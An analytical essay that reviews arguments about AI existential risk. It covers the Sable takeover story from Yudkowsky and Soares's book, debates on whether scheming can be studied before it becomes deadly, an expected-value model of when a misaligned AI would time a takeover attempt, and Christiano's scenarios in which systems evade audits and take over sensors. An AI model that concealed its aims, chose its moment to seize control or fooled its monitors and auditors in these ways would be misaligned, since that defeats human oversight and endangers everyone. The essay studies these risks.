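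Much of the argument that followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional account of a takeover. Its developers let it think overnight for sixteen hours on a huge number of chips, and it works out how to escape their control. Collier saw a new kind of mind waking up with new abilities and desires. Another commenter saw a difference of degree, because earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining but couldn't act on those thoughts. Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of familiar systems, lessons from those systems ought to help contain it.

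The commenter answered with an example from the book. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users still had more success when they asked in Portuguese. The safeguard failed to carry over between two languages that the system knew well, so it might also fail in a system that thinks in an unfamiliar way. But users found this weakness while it was harmless and developers could address it. Collier added that many safeguards have worked. The example is a good reason to test safeguards in new conditions, but it is only weak evidence that all of them will fail.

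### Many Bobs

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to the example of the mock dictator. He argued that AI companies will employ many generations of Bobs between a mock dictator and a real one. The first will do an intern's work, later ones will do the work of junior and then senior employees, and perhaps one will eventually be a real mayor and another will run a province. The story could end in a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak thought very unlikely.

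In his view, researchers only have to apply what they learned from the first few models to the next one, and keep repeating this, rather than go straight from dealing with harmless problems to dealing with a takeover. He also doubted that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a sixteen-hour run. If systems were becoming more inclined to secretly pursue their own aims, he expected people to see increasingly large failures long before any system could kill everyone.

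Barak said that he doesn't expect success by default, that current alignment methods won't be good enough for much stronger systems, and that people might explain away the failures they see. But he disagrees that there will be only a single shot. If catastrophe comes, he expects people to have had many shots and missed them all. In the earlier plumbing comparison, he expects the caretaker's mistake or the owner's delay, not a leak that nobody could see.

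Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that people will probably be able to study scheming before it becomes deadly. (A scheming system hides unwanted aims so that it can act on them later.) But he described a case in which this would be hard. Suppose that, on a hypothetical capability scale, systems can hide their scheming reliably at 60 and take over at 90. Researchers could study only schemers below 60, but their methods would have to work on systems at 90. The schemers they catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Near 60, researchers couldn't tell whether a repair had removed the scheming or only taught the system to hide it better. Greenblatt considered this case fairly pessimistic but not totally implausible.

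Another participant raised a related problem with testing. The measured rate of misbehaviour will fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and developers train them against whatever misbehaviour the tests reveal. This drop will look like progress whether or not the models' underlying aims have changed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous. But he expected it to be fast enough that no AI would take over its company's data centre, cause further trouble and get caught before another AI succeeded. He said that if he did expect several such incidents, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control systems of that strength. Barak pictured many companies releasing models in quick succession, each only modestly different from the last. They disagree about what people will see before a catastrophe,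 so the record of actual incidents is directly relevant.

In a 2025 philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk from AI, Torben Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general form of this hope, which they call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The argument is that a harmless system doesn't turn into a catastrophe in one step, so people will pass several points at which they could stop, repair or redirect what they are building, and a catastrophe would require them to miss every one.

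The weakness of the argument is that people may not use their chances to intervene. They have to recognise that they have reached a checkpoint, and if a system is concealing its aims, they may pass several without knowing it. They also need the power to act, and enough of them have to agree. Harms quotes a part of the book in which officials argue about whether to let an AI build a smarter successor. The cautious side might win, but foreign agents might then steal a copy of the AI and give it to more reckless people, who would not be bound by the officials' decision.

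Checkpoints still matter a good deal. Anyone who predicts disaster has to explain what goes wrong at each one, and the explanations may differ. Failure at every checkpoint is much more likely if the failures share a cause, such as a race between companies or an AI goal that no test detects.

### Smooth capability and an abrupt change in behaviour

Barak expects small attempts to come before large ones. Whether they do depends partly on what an AI stands to lose by failing. Suppose a misaligned system gains one unit of whatever it values if it takes over and loses four if it tries and fails, perhaps because its developers would then delete it and change its successors. If it does nothing, it neither gains nor loses. Let *p* be its chance of success. The expected result of trying is then

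*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4,

which is positive only when *p* is above 80 percent.

| Chance of success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 79% | 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result of trying | −3 | −2 | −1 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| What the system does | waits | waits | waits | waits | tries |

An AI's chance of taking over the world may rise smoothly while its conduct changes abruptly. If it waits until that chance reaches 80 percent, observers will see good behaviour from 20 to 79 percent, and then a takeover attempt. The attempt has only about a one in five chance of failing and leaving anyone to learn from it.

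The result depends heavily on how much the system would lose by failing or by waiting. If it lost only a quarter as much by failing as it gained by succeeding, it would try at any chance of success above 20 percent, and an early attempt would probably fail. A system that expects its developers to replace it with a different one also loses something by waiting. If that loss were two units, it would try at anything above 40 percent, since a poor chance now would be better than no chance later. Competition between generations of AI could therefore produce the visible failures that Barak expects. If a system could instead wait safely until its chance reached 95 percent, it would pass up an attempt at 85 percent.

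This calculation assumes a system with one overriding aim, an accurate estimate of its chances and enough self-control to wait for the right moment. Barak questions all three assumptions. A system with unwanted aims might also want smaller things it could get immediately, such as a better score on its current task, and it would then misbehave in small ways long before a takeover was possible. It might also overestimate its chances and act too early.

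There may also be many copies of a model. Suppose each of a hundred copies has a 2 percent chance of overestimating its prospects and acting too soon. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gives itself away is about 87 percent. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure could be much lower.

Developers might try to trigger an early attempt by making the system overestimate its chances. But if they added five percentage points to its estimate, it would act when its real chance was 75 percent, which would make the experiment dangerous. Inventing an opportunity with no real chance of success would be safer, but the system would have to believe in it, which is the same problem as with the mock dictator.

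### Ten chances to notice

A longer series of systems gives people more opportunities to discover a fault, but those opportunities may not be independent. Suppose ten generations of AI come before the first system that could take over. All ten have the same fault, and each has a 20 percent chance of revealing it. If the chances are independent, the probability that the fault stays hidden throughout is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If the chances are fully correlated, either every generation reveals the fault or none does, and the fault has an 80 percent chance of staying hidden.

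The chances of missing the fault would be fully correlated if the tests for all ten generations had the same blind spot, just as ten people checking a wall with the same faulty damp meter would all miss the same damp. If the chances were independent, doubling the number of generations to twenty would reduce the chance of missing the fault every time to about 1 percent. Under full correlation, it would still be 80 percent. Smaller steps between systems help only to the extent that people can learn something from each step that they couldn't learn from earlier ones.

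The chance of discovery may also change from one generation to the next. Yudkowsky's side expects it to fall as systems get better at hiding. Barak expects failures to grow as companies give AI more responsibility, which should make them easier to notice. Even a modest trend in either direction makes a large difference.

| How ten generations might reveal the fault | Probability that it stays hidden |
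|---|---|
| 20% chance each time, independent | 11% |
| Independent, rising by 2 points a generation, from 20% to 38% | 3% |
| Independent, falling by 2 points a generation, from 20% to 2% | 31% |
| 20% chance each time, fully correlated | 80% |

Barak expects people to see trouble coming, which is close to the first two rows. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires something nearer the last two. They claim that the most dangerous faults depend on a system knowing that it could succeed, and that no weaker system is in that position. If so, testing ten weaker systems instead of one adds little.

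People also have to fix a fault after they notice it. Suppose that each time a fault appears, there is a 50 percent chance that people draw the right lesson and make a lasting repair, and that otherwise they lose the evidence. In the independent case, each generation then has a 10 percent chance of leading to a repair, and the fault has about a 35 percent chance of surviving all ten generations. People who explain away an early failure lose much of the benefit of its having happened early.

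### A different world by then

Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, is sympathetic to a limited version of the book's thesis, that if somebody built a superintelligence with today's techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. But he argues that superintelligence may arrive after years of living with pretty powerful AI, when researchers are much more experienced at controlling such systems and more used to seeing them do unintended harm. To get from the limited thesis to the claim in the book's title, one has to show either that the world will have changed little by then or that the changes won't matter. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second claim, and he thought the book's main gap was that it says almost nothing to support it.

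In a separate exchange with Yudkowsky, Shlegeris suggested that, if progress is gradual, the pessimistic argument depends on there being important phenomena that researchers would not find in weaker models even if they looked harder. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that gathers passages from several critics of the book, quotes him on this point. Bostrom's treacherous turn could be one such phenomenon, provided no weaker system attempts it badly.

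Shlegeris also doubted that the developers in the Sable story would suddenly run their system on far more hardware. He expected them to increase the scale gradually, if only for practical reasons. A commenter asked how gradual the increase would have to be. Suppose developers go from 20,000 chips to 200,000, and bad behaviour first appears at 40,000. They could skip the range in which the system misbehaves openly and reach the range in which it can hide its misbehaviour. Doubling the number of chips each time would be safer, but nobody knows whether even a doubling is small enough, because that depends on how quickly a system learns to conceal a fault.

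The philosopher William MacAskill similarly complained that the first part of the book moves from current models to strong superintelligence and skips the human-like systems in between. He thinks the period with those systems is the crucial one, although he expects AI to speed up its own development considerably. In that period, he argues, people will learn more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like, and they may have vast amounts of AI labour to help align the next generation.

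MacAskill would therefore replace the question of whether people can align superintelligence with several others. Can people align or control a system slightly below human level? Can they and that system then align one at human level? Can all of them together align one that is slightly better? Each step is much smaller than the step from people to superintelligence. He thinks it is a mistake to say that a gradual build-up has little value because there is still a first try on which everyone could die, and he cites Christiano's distinction in support.

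The chain could fail at any step, because people have to trust the systems that help them. A secretly misaligned first helper could sabotage the work on the second. The helpers would also have to work quickly. One commenter compared present-day alignment research to alchemy and said that Shlegeris's hopes amount to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years with AI's help.

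The years in between could also increase the risk. Another commenter expected the spread of useful AI to create economic momentum that would make it harder for people to stop when the systems became really dangerous. The changes Shlegeris describes are good reasons to be less certain about the outcome, but not all of them make survival more likely.

Getting past the first critical try would not end the danger. Developers who aligned one superintelligence might build a smarter one the following year and fail to align it, and nobody could undo that failure. If each attempt independently had a 95 percent chance of success, they would get through ten such systems only about 60 percent of the time. The odds could be better in MacAskill's chain, because a truly aligned system should make the next success more likely, though an undetected fault in an early system would make it less likely.

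### Possible and nearly certain

Most people in these exchanges accept that a misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if progress is gradual, but they disagree over whether such a catastrophe is nearly certain. In the discussion of *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, one participant pointed out that safety engineering can fail abruptly, as it did when cold rubber seals let hot gas escape, destroying the space shuttle *Challenger*. Someone replied that AI safety *might* fail like that, but the book's argument requires that it almost certainly will.

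A chain of claims is hard to make nearly certain because every step has to hold. If each of the five steps from "more capable" to "catastrophe" had a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold 59 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent overall, each would need about a 99 percent chance. Similarly, for a hidden fault to have a 95 percent chance of surviving ten generations unseen, the chance of discovering it could be at most about half a percent per generation if the chances are independent, or 5 percent in total if they are fully correlated.

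Such low chances of discovery aren't impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares would have to argue for them. Pointing out that the last test allows no second try isn't such an argument, because it concerns how bad a mistake would be and not how likely people are to make one. Collier made much the same complaint. She would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, but she thought this one tried to prove that failure is inevitable and didn't succeed. In reply, Harms agreed that the book doesn't provide an argument for certainty. He also rejected the defence that the book is only about present techniques, since what matters is how good alignment methods will be when somebody builds a superintelligence.

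People who reject certainty still give very different estimates. MacAskill has put existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the definition. A participant in the discussion of Shlegeris's review thought that AI systems might well align their successors, but still guessed that misaligned AI would take over in about half of the cases where developers continued at the default pace and devoted a small share of their effort to alignment.

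If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone for the foreseeable future, the only sensible policy would be to prevent anyone from building it in that time. Collier argues that once the outcome is uncertain, people have to compare risks and consider how existing AI might change them. But uncertainty doesn't mean that developers may go ahead. Shlegeris wants the public to demand that developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low. By that standard, an 11 percent chance of missing a fatal fault would be far too high. He also says developers are not on track to justify confidence in the safety of powerful AI.

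## Arguments from small errors that build up unnoticed

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about the first AI system that could take over the world. Other writers describe how people could lose control without such a system. In their accounts, AI improves gradually, most of it does useful work, and people survive each mistake. The danger is that the mistakes add up, or that people slowly lose the ability to correct them.

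### Getting what you can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argues that AI catastrophe probably won't involve a powerful system taking its creators by surprise. His argument starts from the premise that trial and error works well only when people can measure the result fairly soon. You can use it to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work, but it is harder to use it to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded.

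Many goals come in pairs like this. Police can reduce reported crime or actual crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper or the client's real control over resources. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference in ease, because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best.

At first, raising the score also improves what people care about, but eventually the easiest way to raise it does not. Christiano expects companies to make more and more of their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police to reduce complaints by suppressing them. He expects investors who want to use their profits to change the world to end up surrounded by advisers who convince them they have changed it.

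People notice the early cases and respond with better measures and restrictions on the worst abuses, which works for a while. But as the economy becomes more complicated, designing the measures becomes too hard to do by reasoning alone. They hand that job to AI as well and judge its work by something else they can measure. For example, a regulator whose AI aims to minimise complaints would miss problems that don't show up in complaints, just as a police force using such an AI would.

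There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time. Many feel uneasy, but their reforms are poorly aimed, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Well-informed people can still disagree about whether the AI systems' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the time the answer is clear, people can't take back control because human reasoning can no longer compete with the systems that shape what they believe.

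This argument requires the gap between scores and real goals to grow faster than people's ability to measure, and Christiano doesn't estimate either rate. It doesn't require a jump in capability or a system with hidden aims. AI could also improve measurement. For example, a police force could use it to interview every household about crime instead of counting reports, which would help if someone independent could check the interviews.

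### Repairs that leave the hidden faults

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the repairs in more detail. In the story, AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons. Eventually nobody can say why one robot design is better than another, so people judge the systems by results, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive simulated wars.

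Some early results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the city's communications so that everything there looks fine. People fix all three problems by penalising the adviser when a fraud is later discovered, correcting the audits, and watching the city by satellite.

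The systems learn to avoid what people will eventually recognise as fraud, which isn't quite the same as avoiding fraud. Suppose a check finds 90 of 100 faults and people repair them. The check can't detect the remaining ten, so if people run it again it will find nothing, just as it would if no faults were left.

People in the story keep adding checks, such as auditing the auditors and backing up each camera with a hundred others, but AI systems increasingly build and maintain these checks too. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of trouble. At first the warnings lead to real changes. Later, some auditors always report that all is well, while more sceptical ones always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand, and people stop listening to both.

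Everyone knows they no longer understand the economy or the army. For a time they can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts aren't especially surprised, because nobody knew how to build better sensors quickly enough.

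Christiano didn't write this as a forecast. In the story, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He guesses that the whole transition would take between 3 and 30 years. The story is set near the fast end, and he says a much slower version would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He thinks a messier story is also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft so widely that everyone would notice, and the means of correcting them break down much earlier.

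### When trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a more general account in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this works for AI, so he looks for ways it could fail. The best-known ways are sudden jumps in capability and deceptive systems, but he thinks some simpler ones are more robust.

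One argument is that people reward the hiding of problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and more over time because nobody sees the new faults. This can happen without any developer intending it, if the company keeps whatever changes bring the number down.

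Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback does the same thing. In this common way of training chatbots, people rate outputs and training favours the kinds they rate highly. That fixes some problems, but it also favours any mistake that raters consistently overlook, even when the system is weak. Experiments would be needed to measure how strong this effect is.

People may also fail to ask the right question. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world. Nobody has asked the AI whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though it would have said yes. Testing the design as a generator, however thoroughly, would not lead anyone to ask.

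A second AI could suggest questions, but people would have to judge its advice. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. He doesn't know enough chemistry to decide between them, and to run an experiment he would have to follow a procedure he doesn't understand. Still, testing a pinch of powder would show him fairly safely which AI is right, and some disputes between AI advisers may be just as easy to test.

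Companies and governments hide problems all the time. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this because people with twentieth-century technology would have found it hard to wipe out the species, even by accident. A hidden fault is therefore an existential danger only if step 4 also holds and the faulty systems have enough power to do great harm.

### Why the loss might be permanent

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with the philosopher Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

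In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others worse. A modest shock could then spread through the economy, politics and the military, much as one power station's failure can spread through an electrical grid.

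Suppose society has 100 units of spare capacity, loses eight a year to these disruptions and restores five. A shock that uses up 50 units is survivable in year 10, when 70 units remain, but the same shock is not survivable in year 20, when only 40 remain, even though the yearly damage has not grown.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the loss is permanent because the institutions that would rebuild society fail together. Societies have rebuilt after wars and depressions, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. A weakened society is more likely to collapse, but showing that the survivors could never recover requires a further argument.

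*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI replaces human work and thought. Changes in one area speed up changes in another, since economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy.

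In this version, people can't reverse their loss of influence because they would need that same influence to do it. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the strikers' work. Pensioners in many democracies do keep political influence after they stop working, but they live in states that still depend on human workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights and property when a state needs hardly any human workers.

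The second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a gradual process that ends abruptly. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well, because doing good work helps them gain influence. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, influence-seeking systems would have more reason to seem nice.

Some influence-seeking systems would still fail visibly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. But if people dealt with every small failure promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify an expensive remedy. Eventually they would rely on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. From then on, the influence-seeking systems would have little reason to keep behaving well, and a war or a serious cyberattack might start a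 chain of failures. Afterwards, people probably couldn't get rid of the systems that had caused it. This is much like Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems and the threshold is society's dependence on them.

### Reviewers who stop reviewing

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (July 2026) argue that the most serious failure may be the erosion of society's ability to find, dispute and correct errors. They say this starts in ordinary workplaces, where people trust a system that is usually right a little more each time they use it, while severe failures may be too rare to lower that trust. They call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt".

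A company can lose most of the benefit of human review if the reviewer has too little time or evidence to judge the work, or no authority to reject it. AI-generated text also spreads through the web, where people and later AI systems look for information, so the evidence for checking a claim may become less varied.

A more accurate AI can lead to more uncaught errors if its reviewers come to trust it too much. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases and its reviewers catch nine in ten of them, so 1 percent of cases end in an uncaught error. A better system makes mistakes in only 2 percent of cases, but its reviewers have become so trusting that they catch only one in five, so 1.6 percent of cases end in an uncaught error.

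Kasneci and Kasneci offer this as a perspective, with no new data and no estimate of how common the problem is. They cite studies in which people often accepted wrong recommendations from AI, but missing an error during a study doesn't necessarily mean someone has lost the ability to find one. They also don't show that the erosion would be permanent. A hospital that noticed its doctors had stopped checking could retrain them if it still employed people who knew how to check.

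They propose a way to tell whether reviewers who approve nearly everything are checking excellent AI work or aren't really looking. A company can plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Unlike the dashboard in Wentworth's example, this test doesn't depend on faults showing up on their own.

### Useful enough to keep

Shah's question about why people wouldn't repair misaligned systems early applies to all of these arguments. In his response to Adamczewski, he also suggested an answer, which is that a fault may be easy to see but hard to fix, and a weak system with it may still be "aligned enough" to be useful.

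Suppose a company's AI bookkeeper saves it $1 million a year but sometimes conceals awkward transactions, which costs the company $50,000 a year. Keeping the system makes sense. Each year the company gives it more responsibility, so the savings grow by 20 percent and the cost of the fault doubles. The cost first exceeds the savings after six years of this growth, and by then the company may have no human bookkeepers left.

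Shah still expected people to handle the problem. He said this was mostly general faith in humanity, since nobody had a good detailed account of why the problem wouldn't arise or how people would fix it. Another participant in the discussion imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter arguments after each one. Some countries would ban the research and others would accelerate it, hoping that smarter systems would help with alignment. This participant was fairly confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough to avoid disaster, but grew less confident as the transition got shorter.

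Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expects people to see problems coming and doesn't think catastrophic misalignment will happen by default. But he explained why a company might be slow to fix a problem it has seen. A single model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and following instructions, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else.

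Developers can respond faster with filters outside the model that block particular requests, but filters can't fix everything. Shah said his company could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time. He expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research. He is less confident about governance, because it takes different skills and the people who do it may not want to use AI. This is one person's view of one company, but it suggests that developers can fall behind at step 3 even when they know what is wrong.

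### Markets, law and rival systems

Hanson answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) by drawing on what economists call agency problems. Anyone who hires a helper risks getting less than they paid for, because the helper knows and does things the employer can't see. Hanson expects AI helpers to cause such losses too, but thinks the losses will grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work.

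Suppose helpers produce 100 units of value and their employer loses 10 of them through agency problems. If better helpers produce 200 units and the employer loses 20, the employer is twice as well off, with 180 units instead of 90. The better helpers would leave the employer worse off only if the share lost rose from 10 percent to more than 55 percent. Christiano's scenario requires an even larger change.

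Hanson adds that economists usually assume that helpers are perfectly rational and still find fairly modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. He argues that anyone who thinks AI helpers are radically different has to explain why.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that economists had studied situations very different from the ones Christiano describes. Few of the economists' models include helpers who are more intelligent than their employers, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. If Carlier and Davidson are right, the economics is weak evidence for either side.

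Hanson's list of what makes agency problems worse may be more useful than the overall comparison. Employers lose more when they can't observe what helpers know and do, when results are hard to interpret, and when helpers can easily coordinate. All of these conditions hold in Christiano's 2021 story, so Hanson and Christiano disagree less about economics than about whether these conditions will arise.

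As covered earlier, Hanson argues more broadly that competition, law and politics would restrain AI systems as they restrain companies. In Christiano's story, law does help to some extent. When drones begin to threaten cities, new rules make attacks traceable, and people are safe for a long time afterwards. Competition can help or harm. A company loses customers when they discover that it has cheated them, but it also falls behind its competitors if it stops to fix a fault customers can't see.

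A rival AI could expose a fault that people would never find on their own. For example, it could report that a bookkeeping system has hidden money and name the account, which a human could then check. But if it warns that a factory's robots will become dangerous in three years, people may be as helpless to check as Wentworth's medieval lord. The critics' answer is strongest for faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm, and nobody knows how many of the serious faults will be like that.

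### Leaded petrol

Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm that takes too long to appear. Fuel companies added lead because it made engines run more smoothly. He says laboratory tests couldn't have revealed the harm, because it only showed after decades of large-scale use. The dates suggest that people had more warning than he describes.

| Year | What happened | Years since first sale |
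|---|---|---|
| 1923 | American drivers can first buy leaded petrol | 0 |
| 1924 | Workers making the additive die of lead poisoning | 1 |
| 1925 | The physiologist Yandell Henderson warns of slow, widespread poisoning | 2 |
| 1965 | The geochemist Clair Patterson publishes evidence that lead has contaminated the whole population | 42 |
| 1973 | The US government issues its first rules to reduce lead in petrol | 50 |
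| 1996 | A US ban for road vehicles takes effect | 73 |
| 2021 | Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stops | 98 |

Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, most of which the industry then paid for. The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in people who had no unusual exposure to it and concluded that it was natural. Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Kehoe had compared contaminated people with other contaminated people, so he mistook widespread contamination for a natural level.

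For about forty years, the harm to the general public went largely unnoticed, although a few people had predicted it. Patterson's paper then provided strong evidence, but a complete American ban took another 31 years. This delay fits Shah's explanation, since leaded petrol was useful and replacing it meant changing refineries and engines.

The comparison with AI is limited in several ways. Lead didn't change in response to the tests, whereas training can favour faults that the tests miss. Regulators didn't need lead to do their work. The amount of lead in people's blood also fell soon after regulators restricted it, though many people had already suffered lasting damage. People study AI far more closely than they studied lead in the 1920s, which should shorten the first delay. Finally, humanity survived every historical case of slow harm, so we can learn from these cases how long correction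 takes, but not how often it comes too late.

### Unnoticed or tolerated

These arguments depend to different degrees on people failing to see a fault.

| Version | What people don't notice | What they notice but leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, first part | That later scores no longer reflect what they want | A general sense that something is wrong |
| *What failure looks like*, second part | Which systems seek influence for its own sake | Heavy dependence on AI |
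| Christiano's 2021 story | The final failure of the sensors | That nobody understands the systems any more |
| Wentworth | Faults that tests hide or that nobody asks about | Little |
| Kasirzadeh | How close society is to collapse | Most of the individual disruptions |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Perhaps the point of no return | Most of the transfer of power |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | Errors that reviewers no longer catch | Reviews that have become a formality |
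| Shah | Little | A fault in a system that is still useful |

Wentworth's version depends most on unnoticed failures, and the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend would help catch some of them. Better detection would do much less against gradual disempowerment or the problem Shah describes, because people could see either one happening. They would need a replacement for the faulty system, or an agreement that let them stop using it without losing to rivals who kept using it.

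Even in Christiano's 2021 story, where the failure that finally kills people leaves no trace in any report, they have known for years that they can no longer check what the machines are doing. They carry on because they would have to give up too much to stop.

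## Mathematical models of capability growth against correction

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems outgrow people's ability to check them. A mathematical model of such a claim must specify which two quantities are growing, what units they share, and how far one can fall behind the other before harm follows.

### A gap without a scale

Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between AI and its safeguards as

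*G* = *A* − *C*,

where *A* is what AI systems can bring about and *C* is people's ability to control them. If *A* grows faster than *C*, then *G* grows too (d*G*/d*t* > 0). The same is true of any two quantities and their difference. As Sienicki and Sienicki warn, the inequality follows from the notation and is not evidence that AI capability is actually outpacing control.

Showing that capability is outgrowing correction would require measuring both on a common scale, and converting two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't create one. Suppose a capability score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while a safeguards score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Capability has risen by 0.1 more than safeguards. If the assessors had given each safeguard twice as many points, the safeguards score would have risen from 0.4 to 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the rise in capability. A single safeguards score can also hide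 a weak point, since better monitoring of a chatbot can raise the score without protecting a payment system that an AI agent can reach.

Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the problem of units by comparing the interval between important changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess and respond to a change. If a company changes its system every two months and needs six months to respond, it will have made three more changes by the time it has dealt with one. The lag may be harmless if existing restrictions already cover the changes, and the company can also delay a change until it is ready to respond. The danger comes from repeatedly deploying changes before assessing them.

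### How much work people can review

AI growth and human correction can also be compared by counting tasks. Suppose a company's AI systems complete 1,000 tasks a month and people have just enough time to review them all. If AI output doubles every four months and review capacity doubles every twelve, the share that people can review after *t* months is 2^(*t*/12) ÷ 2^(*t*/4), or 2^(−*t*/6), so it halves every six months. The four-month figure is close to recent estimates of how quickly AI time horizons double, but a time horizon measures the length of tasks, not their number.

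| Year | Tasks a month | Tasks people can review | Share reviewed | Unreviewed tasks | Chance of an irreversible error that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1/4 | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 64,000 | 4,000 | 1/16 | 60,000 | 6% |
| 3 | 512,000 | 8,000 | 1/64 | 504,000 | 40% |

In this example, AI output grows at the same rate throughout, with no sudden jump, and reviewers get through twice as much work every year.

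If review capacity also doubled every four months, people would keep reviewing the share of tasks they started with. If that was everything, they would still be reviewing everything in year 3. Had they started with half, they would still be reviewing half, but the number of unreviewed tasks would have grown from 500 to 256,000 a month. If review capacity doubled only once a year, reviewers who could initially handle four times the output would fall behind after one year, and those who could handle sixteen times the output would fall behind after two.

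The last column of the table also assumes that each unreviewed task has a one in a million chance of causing irreversible harm. That number is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were zero, no catastrophe would follow even if people reviewed nothing. If AI systems became more reliable, so that the chance halved every four months, the monthly risk would never reach 0.1 percent. Catastrophe therefore requires both a falling share of reviewed work and a rate of dangerous errors that falls more slowly than the amount of work grows.

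People can also choose which tasks to review instead of picking them at random. If they could identify the 1 percent of tasks capable of irreversible harm, they could keep up with reviewing all of them for about three years and four months. But they would miss a danger like Wentworth's fusion generator, because nobody would have put it in the 1 percent.

### Small risks over many years

A review process that almost always works can still fail if people rely on it for long enough. Suppose the chance of avoiding an irreversible failure is 99 percent each year. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent.

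Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a general formula. If people face a risk *p* of permanently losing control at regular intervals of length *τ*, the probability that they still have control at time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*).

They define the "control half-life" as the time at which this probability reaches one half. It is about 69 years for a 1 percent risk every year, but only 69 months, or less than six years, for a 1 percent risk every month. How often people take a risk can therefore matter as much as how large it is.

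The formula holds the yearly risk constant. If people learned from experience and halved the yearly risk every ten years, starting from 1 percent, they would have about an 82 percent chance of never suffering an irreversible failure. The result also depends on the failures being irreversible. If the 1 percent covered all serious failures and people could recover from nine in ten of them, the chance of a century without an irreversible failure would be about 90 percent.

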